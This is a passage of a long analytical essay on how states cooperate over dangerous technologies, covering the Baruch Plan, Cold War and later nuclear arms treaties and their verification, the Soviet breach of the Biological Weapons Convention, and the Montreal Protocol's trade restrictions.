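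Smaller steps can help. If the opening step risks only 3, and a dishonest partner would reveal itself by not matching it, the necessary confidence falls to about 23 per cent. But a patient cheat would match the early steps that required little of it and stop at one that required a lot. Some concessions are also hard to divide. If a country stops a uranium survey halfway, the surveyors still know what they have learned so far. The importance of a bomb also varies, since ten bombs matter much more against a rival with none than against a rival with a hundred.

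The Americans had few bombs to trade away. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, they had around seven in January 1946, when one military plan assumed 196. Revealing the true number would itself have been a concession, because it would have shown Moscow how little it had to fear. The Soviet Union also wanted to hide its weakness. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any monitoring could have satisfied the Americans without Stalin seeing it as a threat to his state's survival.

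Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, told the president that the negotiations were heading for deadlock. In a July 1946 letter, reprinted in *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence* (Wallace, 1946), he urged a treaty with a definite sequence of steps and asked how Americans would feel if Russia alone had the bomb and had air bases near their coasts. A fixed timetable would have stopped the Americans from postponing disarmament by declaring each stage incomplete, but it would not have removed the risk of going first. Truman later asked Wallace to resign.

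### The vote, and whether either side meant it

Gromyko told the commission's control committee in July that no inspection could guarantee security and that the Americans exaggerated its importance, according to N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. He also denied that his plan relied only on punishment by national governments, since the Security Council could impose sanctions. But with the veto intact, the Soviet Union could block any sanctions against itself.

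The Soviet position then softened. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables in which Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. A scientific adviser had warned in October that the Soviet delegation appeared to oppose verification altogether. By December Gromyko accepted that inspectors could take day-to-day decisions by majority vote, but still insisted on a veto over punishment.

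When the commission voted on 30 December 1946, the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, while the other four great powers and six smaller countries voted in favour (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). Truman, in his *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*, called the result a tribute to the fairness of the American proposal. But none of the nine countries that voted with the United States had a bomb to give up. The vote also did no more than send a report to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could use the veto that Baruch wanted to restrict. The plan had effectively failed by early 1947, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information.

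Historians disagree about whether the United States and the Soviet Union ever had a real chance of agreement. Omnilogy's *Sharing the Atom Bomb* (2020), a reposted essay from about half a century after the events, argues that they might well have reached one if the United States had followed the approach of Acheson and Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War who changed his mind after the bombing of Japan. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, Stimson predicted a secret and desperate arms race if the Americans clung to their monopoly. He thought it mattered less whether the Soviet Union got the bomb in four years or twenty than whether it was a cooperative partner by then. Zaidi and Dafoe are unimpressed by his alternative, a simple pact among the wartime allies, because he gave no thought to safeguards or punishments.

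They conclude that failure was overdetermined. It had several causes, and removing one would probably not have saved the plan. They find every sign that the Acheson-Lilienthal group believed in its plan, but Baruch was weakly committed at best. He and his team preferred no deal to a compromise because they expected the American lead to last for decades. One historian they cite thinks Baruch may have designed the plan as propaganda. Truman had lost interest by mid-1946. Stalin had started a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.

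The crash programme isn't conclusive evidence, because a government that hoped for an agreement would still have wanted a bomb in case the talks failed. Gromyko's recollection is more direct, but he added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. If Stalin wanted a bomb only because he expected Truman to keep his, they were in an assurance game, and better sequencing might have helped. If he wanted one whatever Truman did, they were in a prisoner's dilemma, and no sequence would have worked. The evidence for a prisoner's dilemma seems stronger by June 1946. The autumn of 1945 is harder to judge, partly because Stalin had no detailed plan to reject yet. Zaidi and Dafoe also acknowledge that historians have written much less about the Soviet side.

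Secrecy made the American decision less informed. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, but it took four. Groves could dismiss critics by pointing out that they lacked his information. If American leaders had known how soon their monopoly would end, they might have been more willing to trade it away.

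Zaidi and Dafoe studied this episode for lessons about other powerful technologies, including AI, and found it encouraging that such a radical proposal became official policy. They cautioned that AI differs from nuclear weapons in that companies do most of the development, the accident risks are harder to see, and verification looks harder. A country that can retaliate after a nuclear attack gains little from more bombs, but they saw no obvious point at which more AI capability would stop bringing a strategic advantage.

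### The general case for a world authority

In *What Is a Singleton?* (2006), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a *singleton* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency must be able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world government or a worldwide dictatorship would qualify. Baruch's authority would not have qualified, because states would have kept their armies and nearly all their other powers.

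A singleton could end an arms race by protecting whichever side kept its promise. It could also prevent other kinds of dangerous races, including ones nobody has thought of yet, without a new treaty each time. Bostrom claims only that a singleton could solve problems that a divided world can't, not that it would necessarily be good.

The political scientist Alexander Wendt went further in *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003). He defined a world state as a body with a worldwide monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. He argued that competition under anarchy makes war steadily more destructive, which gives states a growing reason to accept common protection. He also argued that people and nations struggle for recognition as equals, and that any arrangement that denies some of them this recognition is unstable. Wendt expected these pressures to turn the system of states into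 a world state, after intermediate stages of shared rules and collective security.

Wendt's argument is bold, and it is hard to test because it has no deadline. The atomic bomb made war far more destructive, but the great powers have responded with deterrence and treaties rather than a common government. The struggle for recognition has so far produced many more states, as the United Nations has grown from 51 members to 193. Wendt could reply that these nations had to win recognition before they could join anything larger. Even so, pressure toward an outcome does not guarantee it, and a sufficiently destructive war could end the process before it finishes.

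### Consent, tyranny and capture

Creating a world authority by agreement requires the consent of the strongest states, which need protection least and have the most freedom to lose. In 1946 the United States offered to submit to such an authority, on terms that let it keep its advantage until the end of the process. Barnard and colleagues had the best reply to the objection that a leading state has little reason to consent. They argued that the American monopoly would disappear within perhaps five to twenty years anyway, so the country would be exchanging a temporary advantage for lasting security. But a lead is temporary only if a rival is catching up, and that rival has a reason to wait. Stalin expected to match the Americans and could hope for better terms once he had.

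The alternative is conquest, which Olson thought was how most governments began. Zaidi and Dafoe report that in 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed threatening Moscow with an atomic attack on its nuclear facilities unless it accepted the Baruch Plan. The United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and about 50 in 1948, and knew little about where to aim them. Wallace had warned Truman that the Red Army would respond to such an attack by occupying continental Europe. Using force to create an enforcer might therefore have caused the war that the enforcer was supposed to prevent.

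An authority that did get established could become a tyranny. Immanuel Kant feared in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) that a universal monarchy would become a soulless despotism and then collapse into anarchy, and he preferred a federation of free states. A tyranny that didn't collapse may be more frightening, because it might be permanent, whereas anarchy at least leaves room to try again. People can flee a bad national government, compare it with its neighbours, or hope that other countries will defeat it, as the Allies defeated Nazi Germany. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a totalitarian world government could last much longer than past regimes because it would face no outside competition.

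Wendt thought that a despotic world state would be unstable, since its subjects would go on demanding recognition. Those demands might not bring down a despot, particularly one who controlled modern surveillance and every army. Constitutional limits and a division of powers offer more protection, but only if someone can enforce them against the authority. Under the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, member states could have done this by seizing the plants on their soil if the authority abused its power. But the same arrangement would have left the authority unable to compel a great power. An authority strong enough to coerce its most powerful members would probably be too strong for them to overthrow.

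Whoever controlled such an authority could use it against everyone else. Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a Soviet physicist who advised Gromyko's delegation, predicted in 1946 that an international control organisation would "in reality" probably be American. The vote that December gave Moscow little reason to think otherwise. In a body that decided by majority and allowed no veto, the Soviet Union could expect to keep losing by similar margins. Giving each great power a veto would calm that fear, but it would also let each one block action against itself. Fearon's point about bargaining is especially relevant here because such an authority is meant to last, and the longer an arrangement will last, the more reason states have to bargain hard over its terms.

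### An authority for one technology

One way to reduce all of these dangers is to give an authority power over a single technology and leave everything else to states. Barnard and colleagues wanted to centralise no more than security required, so that states would not feel they were giving up too much. States that would never accept a world government might accept a world uranium company, and if somebody seized control of the company, states would still have their armies and taxes. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) draws the more modest lesson that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. One example is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which governments founded in 1957 with much weaker powers than Baruch wanted.

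A narrow authority only works if the technology has a clear boundary. Atomic energy came unusually close to having one because, as Barnard and colleagues noted, no large programme was possible without uranium. But they also relied on "denaturing", or mixing reactor fuel with material that was supposed to make it unusable in bombs, and this did not work as they had hoped. They expected new discoveries to move the line between safe and dangerous work, so somebody would have needed the power to redraw it.

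A ban on one weapon also affects the balance of military power. The Americans wanted atomic bombs partly to offset the much larger Soviet army in Europe, so giving up only the bombs would have left them weaker overall. Groves held that the United States could do so only once the world had outlawed war and could enforce the ban. Baruch told the commission that a country giving up a winning weapon needed a guarantee against other weapons, including biological weapons and gas, and perhaps against war. By that reasoning, an authority over one decisive weapon would have to keep expanding until it was something like a world state.

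## Nuclear and biological arms treaties: agreements with and without inspection

For a quarter of a century after the Baruch Plan failed, the United States and the Soviet Union had no agreed limit on their main nuclear weapons. In April 1972, they and many other states signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned a whole class of weapons but provided no inspectors. Less than seven weeks later, in May, the two countries signed two nuclear agreements. These only capped certain weapons, but each side could check the caps by satellite.

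The nuclear limits, which later treaties tightened, mostly held for fifty years. The Soviet Union violated the biological ban from the start, with the largest germ weapons programme in history. No authority stood above the United States or the Soviet Union in either case, so the contrast is some evidence that verification (checking that others are keeping an agreement) can achieve much of what an enforcer would. But missiles are much easier to count than microbes, which weakens that evidence.

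### How a defence can look like a threat

Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) explains how two states that want only to be safe can still frighten each other into an arms race. A state that arms to protect itself usually also becomes better able to attack. Its neighbour can't be sure of its intentions and arms in turn, which seems to confirm the first state's fears. Jervis called this the security dilemma and argued that its severity depends on two variables.

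How safe rival states feel depends partly on two variables. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage. If a state must spend more than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack, both will feel unsafe at any level of spending. If striking first gives an advantage, a crisis can start a war that neither side wanted. The second variable is whether observers can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. If they can, a peaceful state can buy only defensive weapons, and states get a warning when a rival buys offensive ones.

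| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons look alike | Most dangerous: even peaceful states must arm as if to attack | Rivals alarm each other, but both can be safe |
| Weapons can be told apart | Aggression may pay, but others can see it coming | Safest |

Nuclear weapons reverse the usual meaning of "offensive" and "defensive". Neither superpower could stop a large missile attack, so each relied on being able to retaliate after one. A missile hidden in a submarine is therefore defensive, since it protects its owner by making retaliation certain. A missile shield over a city can serve an offensive purpose because it weakens the other side's ability to retaliate.

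Missile defences can give a country a reason to strike first. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 single-warhead missiles in underground silos, and a warhead aimed at a silo destroys the missile inside 80 per cent of the time. If one country fires all its missiles, it destroys 800 of the other's, leaving 200 for retaliation. With 200 interceptors, each able to stop one missile, the attacker could block all 200. If the other country fired everything first instead, the same interceptors would still let 800 missiles through.

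Putting several warheads on each missile has a similar effect. If each missile carries ten warheads, an attacker needs only 100 missiles to destroy the same 800, and then has 900 left against the defender's 200. Jervis's two variables therefore suggest that a useful nuclear treaty would restrict shields and missiles with many warheads. Of the two, the superpowers managed to restrict only shields in 1972.

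### From satellites to factory gates

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union produced two agreements in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors per site, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. An interim agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years.

The United States and the Soviet Union chose limits that they could check. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, arms agreements became more common as satellites and other remote sensors improved. The ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water left out underground tests partly because the two sides couldn't agree on how many inspections those would need. In 1972 they agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites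 or hide weapons from them. Satellite images can show a silo or a submarine under construction, but not how many warheads a missile carries. The interim agreement of 1972 capped launchers but not warheads, and both countries spent the 1970s fitting several warheads to each missile.

| Agreement | What it limited | How the parties checked |
|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Missile defences | Satellites |
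| SALT interim agreement, 1972 | Missile launchers | Satellites |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, all destroyed | Satellites, exchanged data, inspections, a permanent watch at one factory in each country |
| START, 1991 | 6,000 warheads, 1,600 missiles and bombers | The same methods, with 12 types of inspection |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | 2,200 deployed warheads by the end of 2012 | No provisions of its own |
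| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads, with caps on missiles, bombers and launchers | Satellites, exchanged data, 18 inspections a year |

SALT II, signed in 1979, would have gone further than SALT I, but the US Senate never approved it. The INF Treaty was the first to allow large numbers of inspectors into the United States and the Soviet Union, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles under it by 1991.

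START, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, applied the same methods to long-range missiles. Some Soviet missiles travelled on trucks and trains, which satellites could lose track of, so American inspectors stayed outside the factory at Votkinsk and counted the missiles as they came out. Each mobile missile had a serial number, and the Soviet Union had to report when it moved between bases. If inspectors found a missile with the wrong number at a base, they would know something was wrong. The Congressional Research Service reports that to get this access, the Americans had to declare one of their own missiles mobile, so that the Soviets could monitor an American factory in the same way.

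None of this could prove that a hidden missile didn't exist. In the 1970s, the United States required high confidence that it could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and cancel its benefit. The Reagan administration asked for more, arguing that even militarily insignificant cheating did political harm if it went unanswered, but the Congressional Research Service found the two standards quite similar in practice. A state that expects the other side to catch up before it can benefit from a violation has little reason to cheat, even if no court will punish it. As in the repeated game described earlier, deterrence depends on how long cheating stays hidden.

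Some American critics accepted that the satellites would catch violations but doubted that anybody would respond to them. The Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk tested this doubt. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outward, because one placed inland could help to guide interceptors. In 1983 American satellites found one under construction deep in Siberia. Moscow insisted for years that it was for tracking objects in space. The United States stayed in the treaty and didn't build a forbidden radar of its own, but it refused to conclude START while the Soviet one stood. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation, and the Soviet Union dismantled the radar.

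The critics were partly right, since six years is a long time to wait. But the radar was detected early enough for a slow and fairly mild response to work. It never came into operation, and the Soviet Union gained nothing from building it.

### What ten inspections a year can find

New START, which came into force in February 2011, was the last treaty in the series. It allowed each country up to 1,550 deployed strategic (long-range) warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that START had assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, whereas New START counted the warheads actually on each missile. A bomber counted as one warhead, though it could carry 16 to 20, because neither side normally kept bombs loaded on its aircraft.

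Inspectors had to look inside missiles to count the warheads they actually carried. New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Up to ten could be at bases with deployed weapons, where inspectors picked a missile at short notice and counted the objects on top of it. The hosts could cover these objects with a shroud. The other eight inspections were for sites that held only undeployed equipment. START had allowed 28 short-notice inspections, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* notes that each inspection under the new treaty checked more and that Russia had fewer sites left to inspect.

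Ten missiles a year sounds like very few. Suppose a country has 400 missiles and secretly adds a warhead to some of them, and inspectors choose ten at random. If a fraction *f* of the missiles carry an extra warhead, the chance of finding at least one is

$$1-(1-f)^{10}$$

| Missiles with an extra warhead | Extra warheads | Chance of discovery in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8 | 18% |
| 10% | 40 | 65% |
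| 25% | 100 | 94% |

A state that added eight warheads to 1,550 would probably go undetected for a year, but the addition would make no real difference. Adding a hundred would increase the total by about 6 per cent, still a modest gain, and would almost certainly be detected. Inspecting a small sample is therefore enough to catch violations that matter.

The inspections also helped confirm the large amount of information the two countries exchanged. According to *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012), a fact sheet from the US State Department's Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance, each country carried out all 18 of its permitted inspections in 2011. By May 2012 they had exchanged more than 2,300 notifications, including one whenever a heavy bomber left its home country for more than a day. Every six months they also exchanged a full list of their weapons and each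 one's location. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left Votkinsk, so the United States knew when to watch for it by satellite.

### Without inspectors, and then without a treaty

The United States and Russia suspended New START inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In 2022 the United States tried to restart the visits, but Russia refused. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, Vladimir Putin said Russia would return only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and brought Britain and France into arms talks. He also promised to keep to the treaty's main limits.

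*The End of New START*, a fact sheet from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes how the United States responded in kind, withholding its own data and barring Russian inspectors from American bases. The United States did not add warheads. This was the kind of mild reciprocity that Ostrom's villagers and students preferred to permanent defection, but it did not bring Russia back.

In the following years, satellites alone could give confidence about large violations but not small ones. Russia's last declaration, in September 2022, listed 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. In its finding for 2024, the State Department had high confidence that Russia had done nothing large-scale above the limits, but thought that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" (quoted in Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026, *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*). That is close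 to what the arithmetic above would predict, because satellites can see the new silos, submarines or convoys to storage sites that a large violation involves, but not a few extra warheads inside existing missiles.

In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year after the treaty expired. Donald Trump called it a good idea, but Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that the United States had still not formally replied when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Trump wanted a new and better treaty. American officials complained that New START did not limit Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, which Kristensen and colleagues estimate at nearly 1,800, and did not include China. Schneider (2026), in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?*, added that Russia had already stopped implementing the treaty, so an extension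 would have bound only the United States.

A few days after the expiry, Russia's foreign minister said that Moscow would stay within the limits only as long as the United States did. Knox (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*, estimates that the two countries could field hundreds more weapons within weeks and double their deployed forces within a few years. Kristensen and colleagues put Russia's possible increase at up to 60 per cent. Russia could arm its bombers within days, but refitting its submarines could take months and its land-based missiles several years.

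Neither side seems to have begun such a build-up in the first months. *Gatilov* (Mamrov, 2026), a report for the Russian state news site Vesti, says that Russia's ambassador in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, acknowledged in July 2026 that Washington was not yet talking about more warheads. He complained that it had said it was ready to use its reserves and to convert some aircraft back to nuclear missions. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) describes Pentagon plans that would give short-range nuclear weapons a larger role, but rely less on long-range ones to destroy enemy forces before the enemy could use them. That mission has historically been a main driver of arms races, as Jervis's argument would suggest, and dropping it would remove one of the reasons to build more weapons.

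Arms control talks have hardly started. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti (2026) reported in October 2026 that, according to deputy foreign minister Sergey Ryabkov, Russia had no arms control dialogue with Washington beyond occasional meetings on the margins of other events. On 19 November the presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). In a small change that may matter more, Xi Jinping did not repeat China's usual position that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before it will negotiate.

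China makes any new arms agreement harder to design. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 600 warheads and is making more, and the Pentagon expects it to have 1,000 by 2030. Two rivals can settle on equal numbers, but with three, each may fear that the other two will join against it. Three countries can't each have as many weapons as the other two combined unless all have none. If the United States built enough to match Russia and China combined, Russia would face a much larger American force and might respond. The problem is milder if each country needs only enough weapons to retaliate after an attack, because that number depends less on how many rivals it has. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, seemed to move in this direction in August 2026, when he said that neither the United States nor China would be able to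 dominate absolutely.

### A ban with no inspectors

The members of the Biological Weapons Convention promised never to develop, make or keep germs or toxins for hostile purposes, but they could still work with the same organisms for medicine and for protection against attack. That exception was unavoidable, since nobody can test a vaccine against anthrax without growing anthrax. As a result, a permitted laboratory and a forbidden one could contain the same organisms and equipment. In Jervis's terms, the offensive and defensive weapons looked alike. The Acheson-Lilienthal advisers had faced a similar ambiguity with uranium plants.

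A member that suspected another of breaking the treaty could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. American leaders did not think this mattered much, because the United States had already given up biological weapons. Richard Nixon had renounced them unilaterally in 1969, on advice that they added little for a country with nuclear bombs.

Soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that developed biological weapons under the cover of a civilian drug and vaccine business. Ken Alibek, its deputy head until 1992, later defected and wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that it employed more than 30,000 people at its peak in the late 1980s, with others working for the military and the agriculture ministry. According to him, a single plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan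 could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year during wartime. Scientists also worked on plague, smallpox and antibiotic-resistant strains. Alibek is the main source for several of these claims, and he had reasons to impress his American hosts, but other defectors, documents and later site visits have confirmed the broad picture.

An early clue reached the outside world in April 1979, when anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, a closed industrial city in the Urals, and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected a military laboratory in the city but could not get in to check, and some Western scientists found the meat story plausible. One of them, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, reached the city with a team in 1992. Their paper, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), plotted where the victims had been on a day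 in early April 1979. Most had been in a narrow strip running south from the laboratory, and livestock had died further along the same line, which matched the wind that day. The team estimated that less than a gram of spores could have caused the outbreak, an amount far too small for satellites to detect.

Boris Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979. In 1992, as president of Russia, he admitted that the military had caused the outbreak and that the Soviet programme had continued in breach of the convention, and he ordered the programme to end. Moscow had taken 13 years to admit what happened at Sverdlovsk and about 20 to admit the programme, whereas the Krasnoyarsk radar was visible from space within a few years of the first digging.

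Many people in Biopreparat believed that the Americans were cheating too. Alibek wrote that he believed it until December 1991, when he toured former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation and found them abandoned or converted. The United States had kept its promise but had no way to prove it. If Soviet leaders shared Alibek's belief, they may have been in something like an assurance game, in which inspections would have helped by showing that the United States was complying. But they may also have wanted the weapons regardless and found the accusation convenient. The visit did not convince everyone in the delegation, and Alibek recalled pressure to report that the Americans were still cheating.

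In the 1990s, governments negotiated a protocol to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention. Members would declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, accept visits, and submit to investigations when accused. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Its negotiator said the measures would expose biodefence work and companies' trade secrets without catching determined cheats. Supporters replied that some checking was better than none, and that the Americans were holding the protocol to a standard no arms treaty could meet.

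A few weeks later *The New York Times* revealed that the Pentagon had built a small germ factory in Nevada from ordinary commercial equipment, to see how easily another country could do the same unnoticed. The factory made only harmless bacteria. The project supported the claim that cheating would be hard to detect, but a rival that discovered it might also have mistaken it for a weapons programme.

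The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors. In November 2022 the Security Council voted on its first formal complaint under the treaty, in which Russia accused the United States of running military biological programmes in Ukraine. Only Russia and China supported an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. The accusation was unconvincing, but there was no standing body of experts to examine it. A month later the convention's members set up a working group on ways to strengthen the treaty, including verification. The group must decide by consensus, and at the end of 2024 it failed to agree on a package that would have created a further group on compliance. In September 2025 Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification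 system, but he gave no details of how it would work.

### Inspection or inspectability

Inspections may not explain why the nuclear limits held and the biological ban failed, because governments agree to inspections where inspections can work. Fearon argues that serious negotiations cluster around problems that can be monitored. Missiles are easier to monitor because they are large, expensive and few, and they need bases and flight tests, whereas a deadly culture can be stored in a freezer and regrown from a drop. The biological ban might have failed even with inspectors, and the nuclear limits might have survived without them.

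A few cases come closer to separating the effect of inspection from the effect of weapons being easy to count. In some, the weapons were easy to count but there were no inspectors on the ground. One example is Russia's behaviour after 2022, which suggests that inspectors were not essential for stopping large violations over a few years. The INF Treaty is less reassuring. Its inspections ended in 2001, as planned, and in 2014 the United States accused Russia of having tested a forbidden cruise missile, the 9M729. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Kristensen and colleagues report that in early 2026, debris in Ukraine confirmed that Russia had fired the missile in the war. Inspectors might not have caught this violation either, since they had mainly visited sites connected with the old missiles. Even so, Russia had developed the new missile far enough to break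 the treaty before US protests had any effect.

Like biological weapons, chemical weapons can be made in ordinary factories and hidden, but the 1993 treaty that bans them has a permanent inspectorate. Its inspectors oversaw the destruction of more than 70,000 tonnes of declared weapons, completed in 2023. They did not prevent Syria from hiding part of its stock. In 2017 they certified that Russia had destroyed everything it had declared, and six months later someone used a Russian-developed nerve agent to poison a former spy in England. Inspection seems to have worked well for large stockpiles but poorly for small, secret ones.

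The only serious attempt to inspect a biological programme took place in Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. United Nations inspectors found that the country had imported tens of tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. In 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological weapons. Inspectors can therefore detect a large biological programme, and the Soviet Union's Biopreparat was much larger than Iraq's. When British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in 1991, they saw equipment that made little sense for vaccines, though a defector had told them where to look. Inspectors with real access would probably have found signs of the Soviet programme well before 1992.

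After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council could order it to admit inspectors and keep it under sanctions until it did. No one could have forced the Soviet Union to admit them. In 1992 Russia agreed to let the Americans and British visit its biological sites, but the arrangement broke down within a few years over access to the military ones, which no outsider has ever inspected. A great power accepts inspection only as far as it chooses, and it is more willing when a visit reveals little beyond what the treaty covers. Inspectors can count shrouded warheads without learning their design, but a visit to a laboratory is more likely to reveal work the treaty doesn't cover.

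I would not read the contrast as proof that inspectors make the difference by themselves.

The safer conclusion is that checking works when a violation large enough to matter is also large enough to detect, and that inspectors make more such violations detectable. For long-range missiles, inspections made it possible to check warheads as well as silos. For biological weapons, inspectors might have exposed a programme as large as Biopreparat, but they would not have found a gram of spores.

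### Did the treaties only record what both sides wanted?

A more sceptical view is that verification hardly mattered, because states sign only limits they mean to observe anyway. Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary, told the Senate that the Moscow Treaty of 2002 needed no verification because it "simply codifies unilateral announced intentions and reductions". The Congressional Research Service reported that most analysts expected Russia's forces to shrink with or without New START, as old missiles wore out. The biological convention fits this view best, since the United States had already given up its weapons and complied, while the Soviet Union still wanted them and did not comply.

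The theory explains the INF Treaty less well. Both countries had spent heavily on the missiles they destroyed, and many of the American ones had been in Europe for only a few years. The theory doesn't fit the ABM Treaty well either. The United States had planned a much larger defence before 1972, and when it seriously wanted one again, it had to leave the treaty, which it did in 2002. New START also made each side do things it would not have done alone. Russia strongly resisted sharing data from its missile tests but eventually agreed to share some, on up to five launches a year. The US Navy sealed four of the 24 launch tubes on each of its missile submarines, according to the defence news site TWZ, and Russian officials complained that they could not be sure the tubes would stay sealed.

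The theory also treats what a state wants as fixed, but in an arms race it depends largely on what the state thinks its rival has. During the Cold War, American planners who could not count Soviet missiles had to allow for more than they had seen. Better counts reduced that margin and, with it, the demand for weapons. So two governments could both want low numbers in 2010 partly because they had been inspecting each other since the late 1980s. If that is right, the restraint of 2026 may depend on knowledge that is going out of date. Russia has promised to stay within the old limits as long as the United States does, but no Russian inspector has counted the warheads on an American missile since 2020.

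## The Montreal Protocol: a treaty that made staying out costly

The arms treaties helped members catch one another cheating, but unlike the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they put no pressure on countries that stayed out. The protocol's members agreed to cut chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, because these destroy the ozone layer that shields life from ultraviolet radiation. They also agreed to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined, and the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, reported in November 2026 that countries had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances.

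Countries were tempted to free ride. As the OECD has pointed out, ozone-depleting chemicals do the same damage wherever they are released. A country that kept making CFCs would benefit from everyone else's cuts, and might attract the factories that other countries had closed.

### The trade ban

The original text, reprinted in the British Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), restricted trade with non-members in stages. Members had to ban imports of CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. A ban on products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, would follow once members had agreed a list. Members also promised not to subsidise the export of CFC factories to non-members.

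The treaty limited industrial countries' exports to non-members through its caps on consumption. It defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports, but from 1993 these countries could no longer subtract exports to non-members. A country that made 100 tonnes and sold 20 to a non-member therefore had to report consumption of 100 tonnes instead of 80, so the sale used up part of its own allowance.

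A non-member could escape the ban by keeping to the treaty's limits and supplying data to prove it. Because the penalty was for using the chemicals rather than for refusing to sign, it was easier to defend against a charge of discrimination. According to Brack, who studied the trade rules, negotiators later disagreed about their purpose. Some thought the main aim was to get more countries to join, while others saw that as a side effect of stopping the industry from moving abroad. The aim of preventing relocation helps explain why the threat was credible, since members had their own reasons to keep out goods from relocated factories.

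Some invented numbers show how such a ban can tip countries into joining. Suppose unrestricted trade in CFCs and the goods containing them is worth 20 to a country, and that giving up CFCs costs it 5 more than it gains from its own small effect on the ozone layer. Without a ban, every country stays out. With one, members and outsiders can't trade with each other, so everyone loses some partners. If a share *p* of a country's trading partners have joined, it loses 20*p* by staying out. By joining, it loses 20(1 − *p*) in trade and pays the 5. Joining is cheaper when

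$$20p > 20(1-p) + 5$$

which means when *p* is above 62.5 per cent.

| Trading partners that have joined | Cost of staying out | Cost of joining |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 21 |
| 50% | 10 | 15 |
| 62.5% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 90% | 18 | 7 |

The trade ban turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which a state loses by joining before enough others have joined but gains by joining once they have. The remaining difficulty is reaching that threshold.

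The treaty dealt with this by not taking effect until at least 11 countries, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption in 1986, had ratified it. Until then nobody had to cut anything or give up any trade, so ratifying committed a country only if enough others joined, and carried little risk. In the example above, a ban that begins when two-thirds have joined begins just past the tipping point (although a share of consumption isn't the same as a share of trading partners). The drawback is that a few large countries can block the treaty. The United States and the European Community each used a little under a third of the world's CFCs, so in practice the treaty needed both. Both ratified, and it took effect on 1 January 1989.

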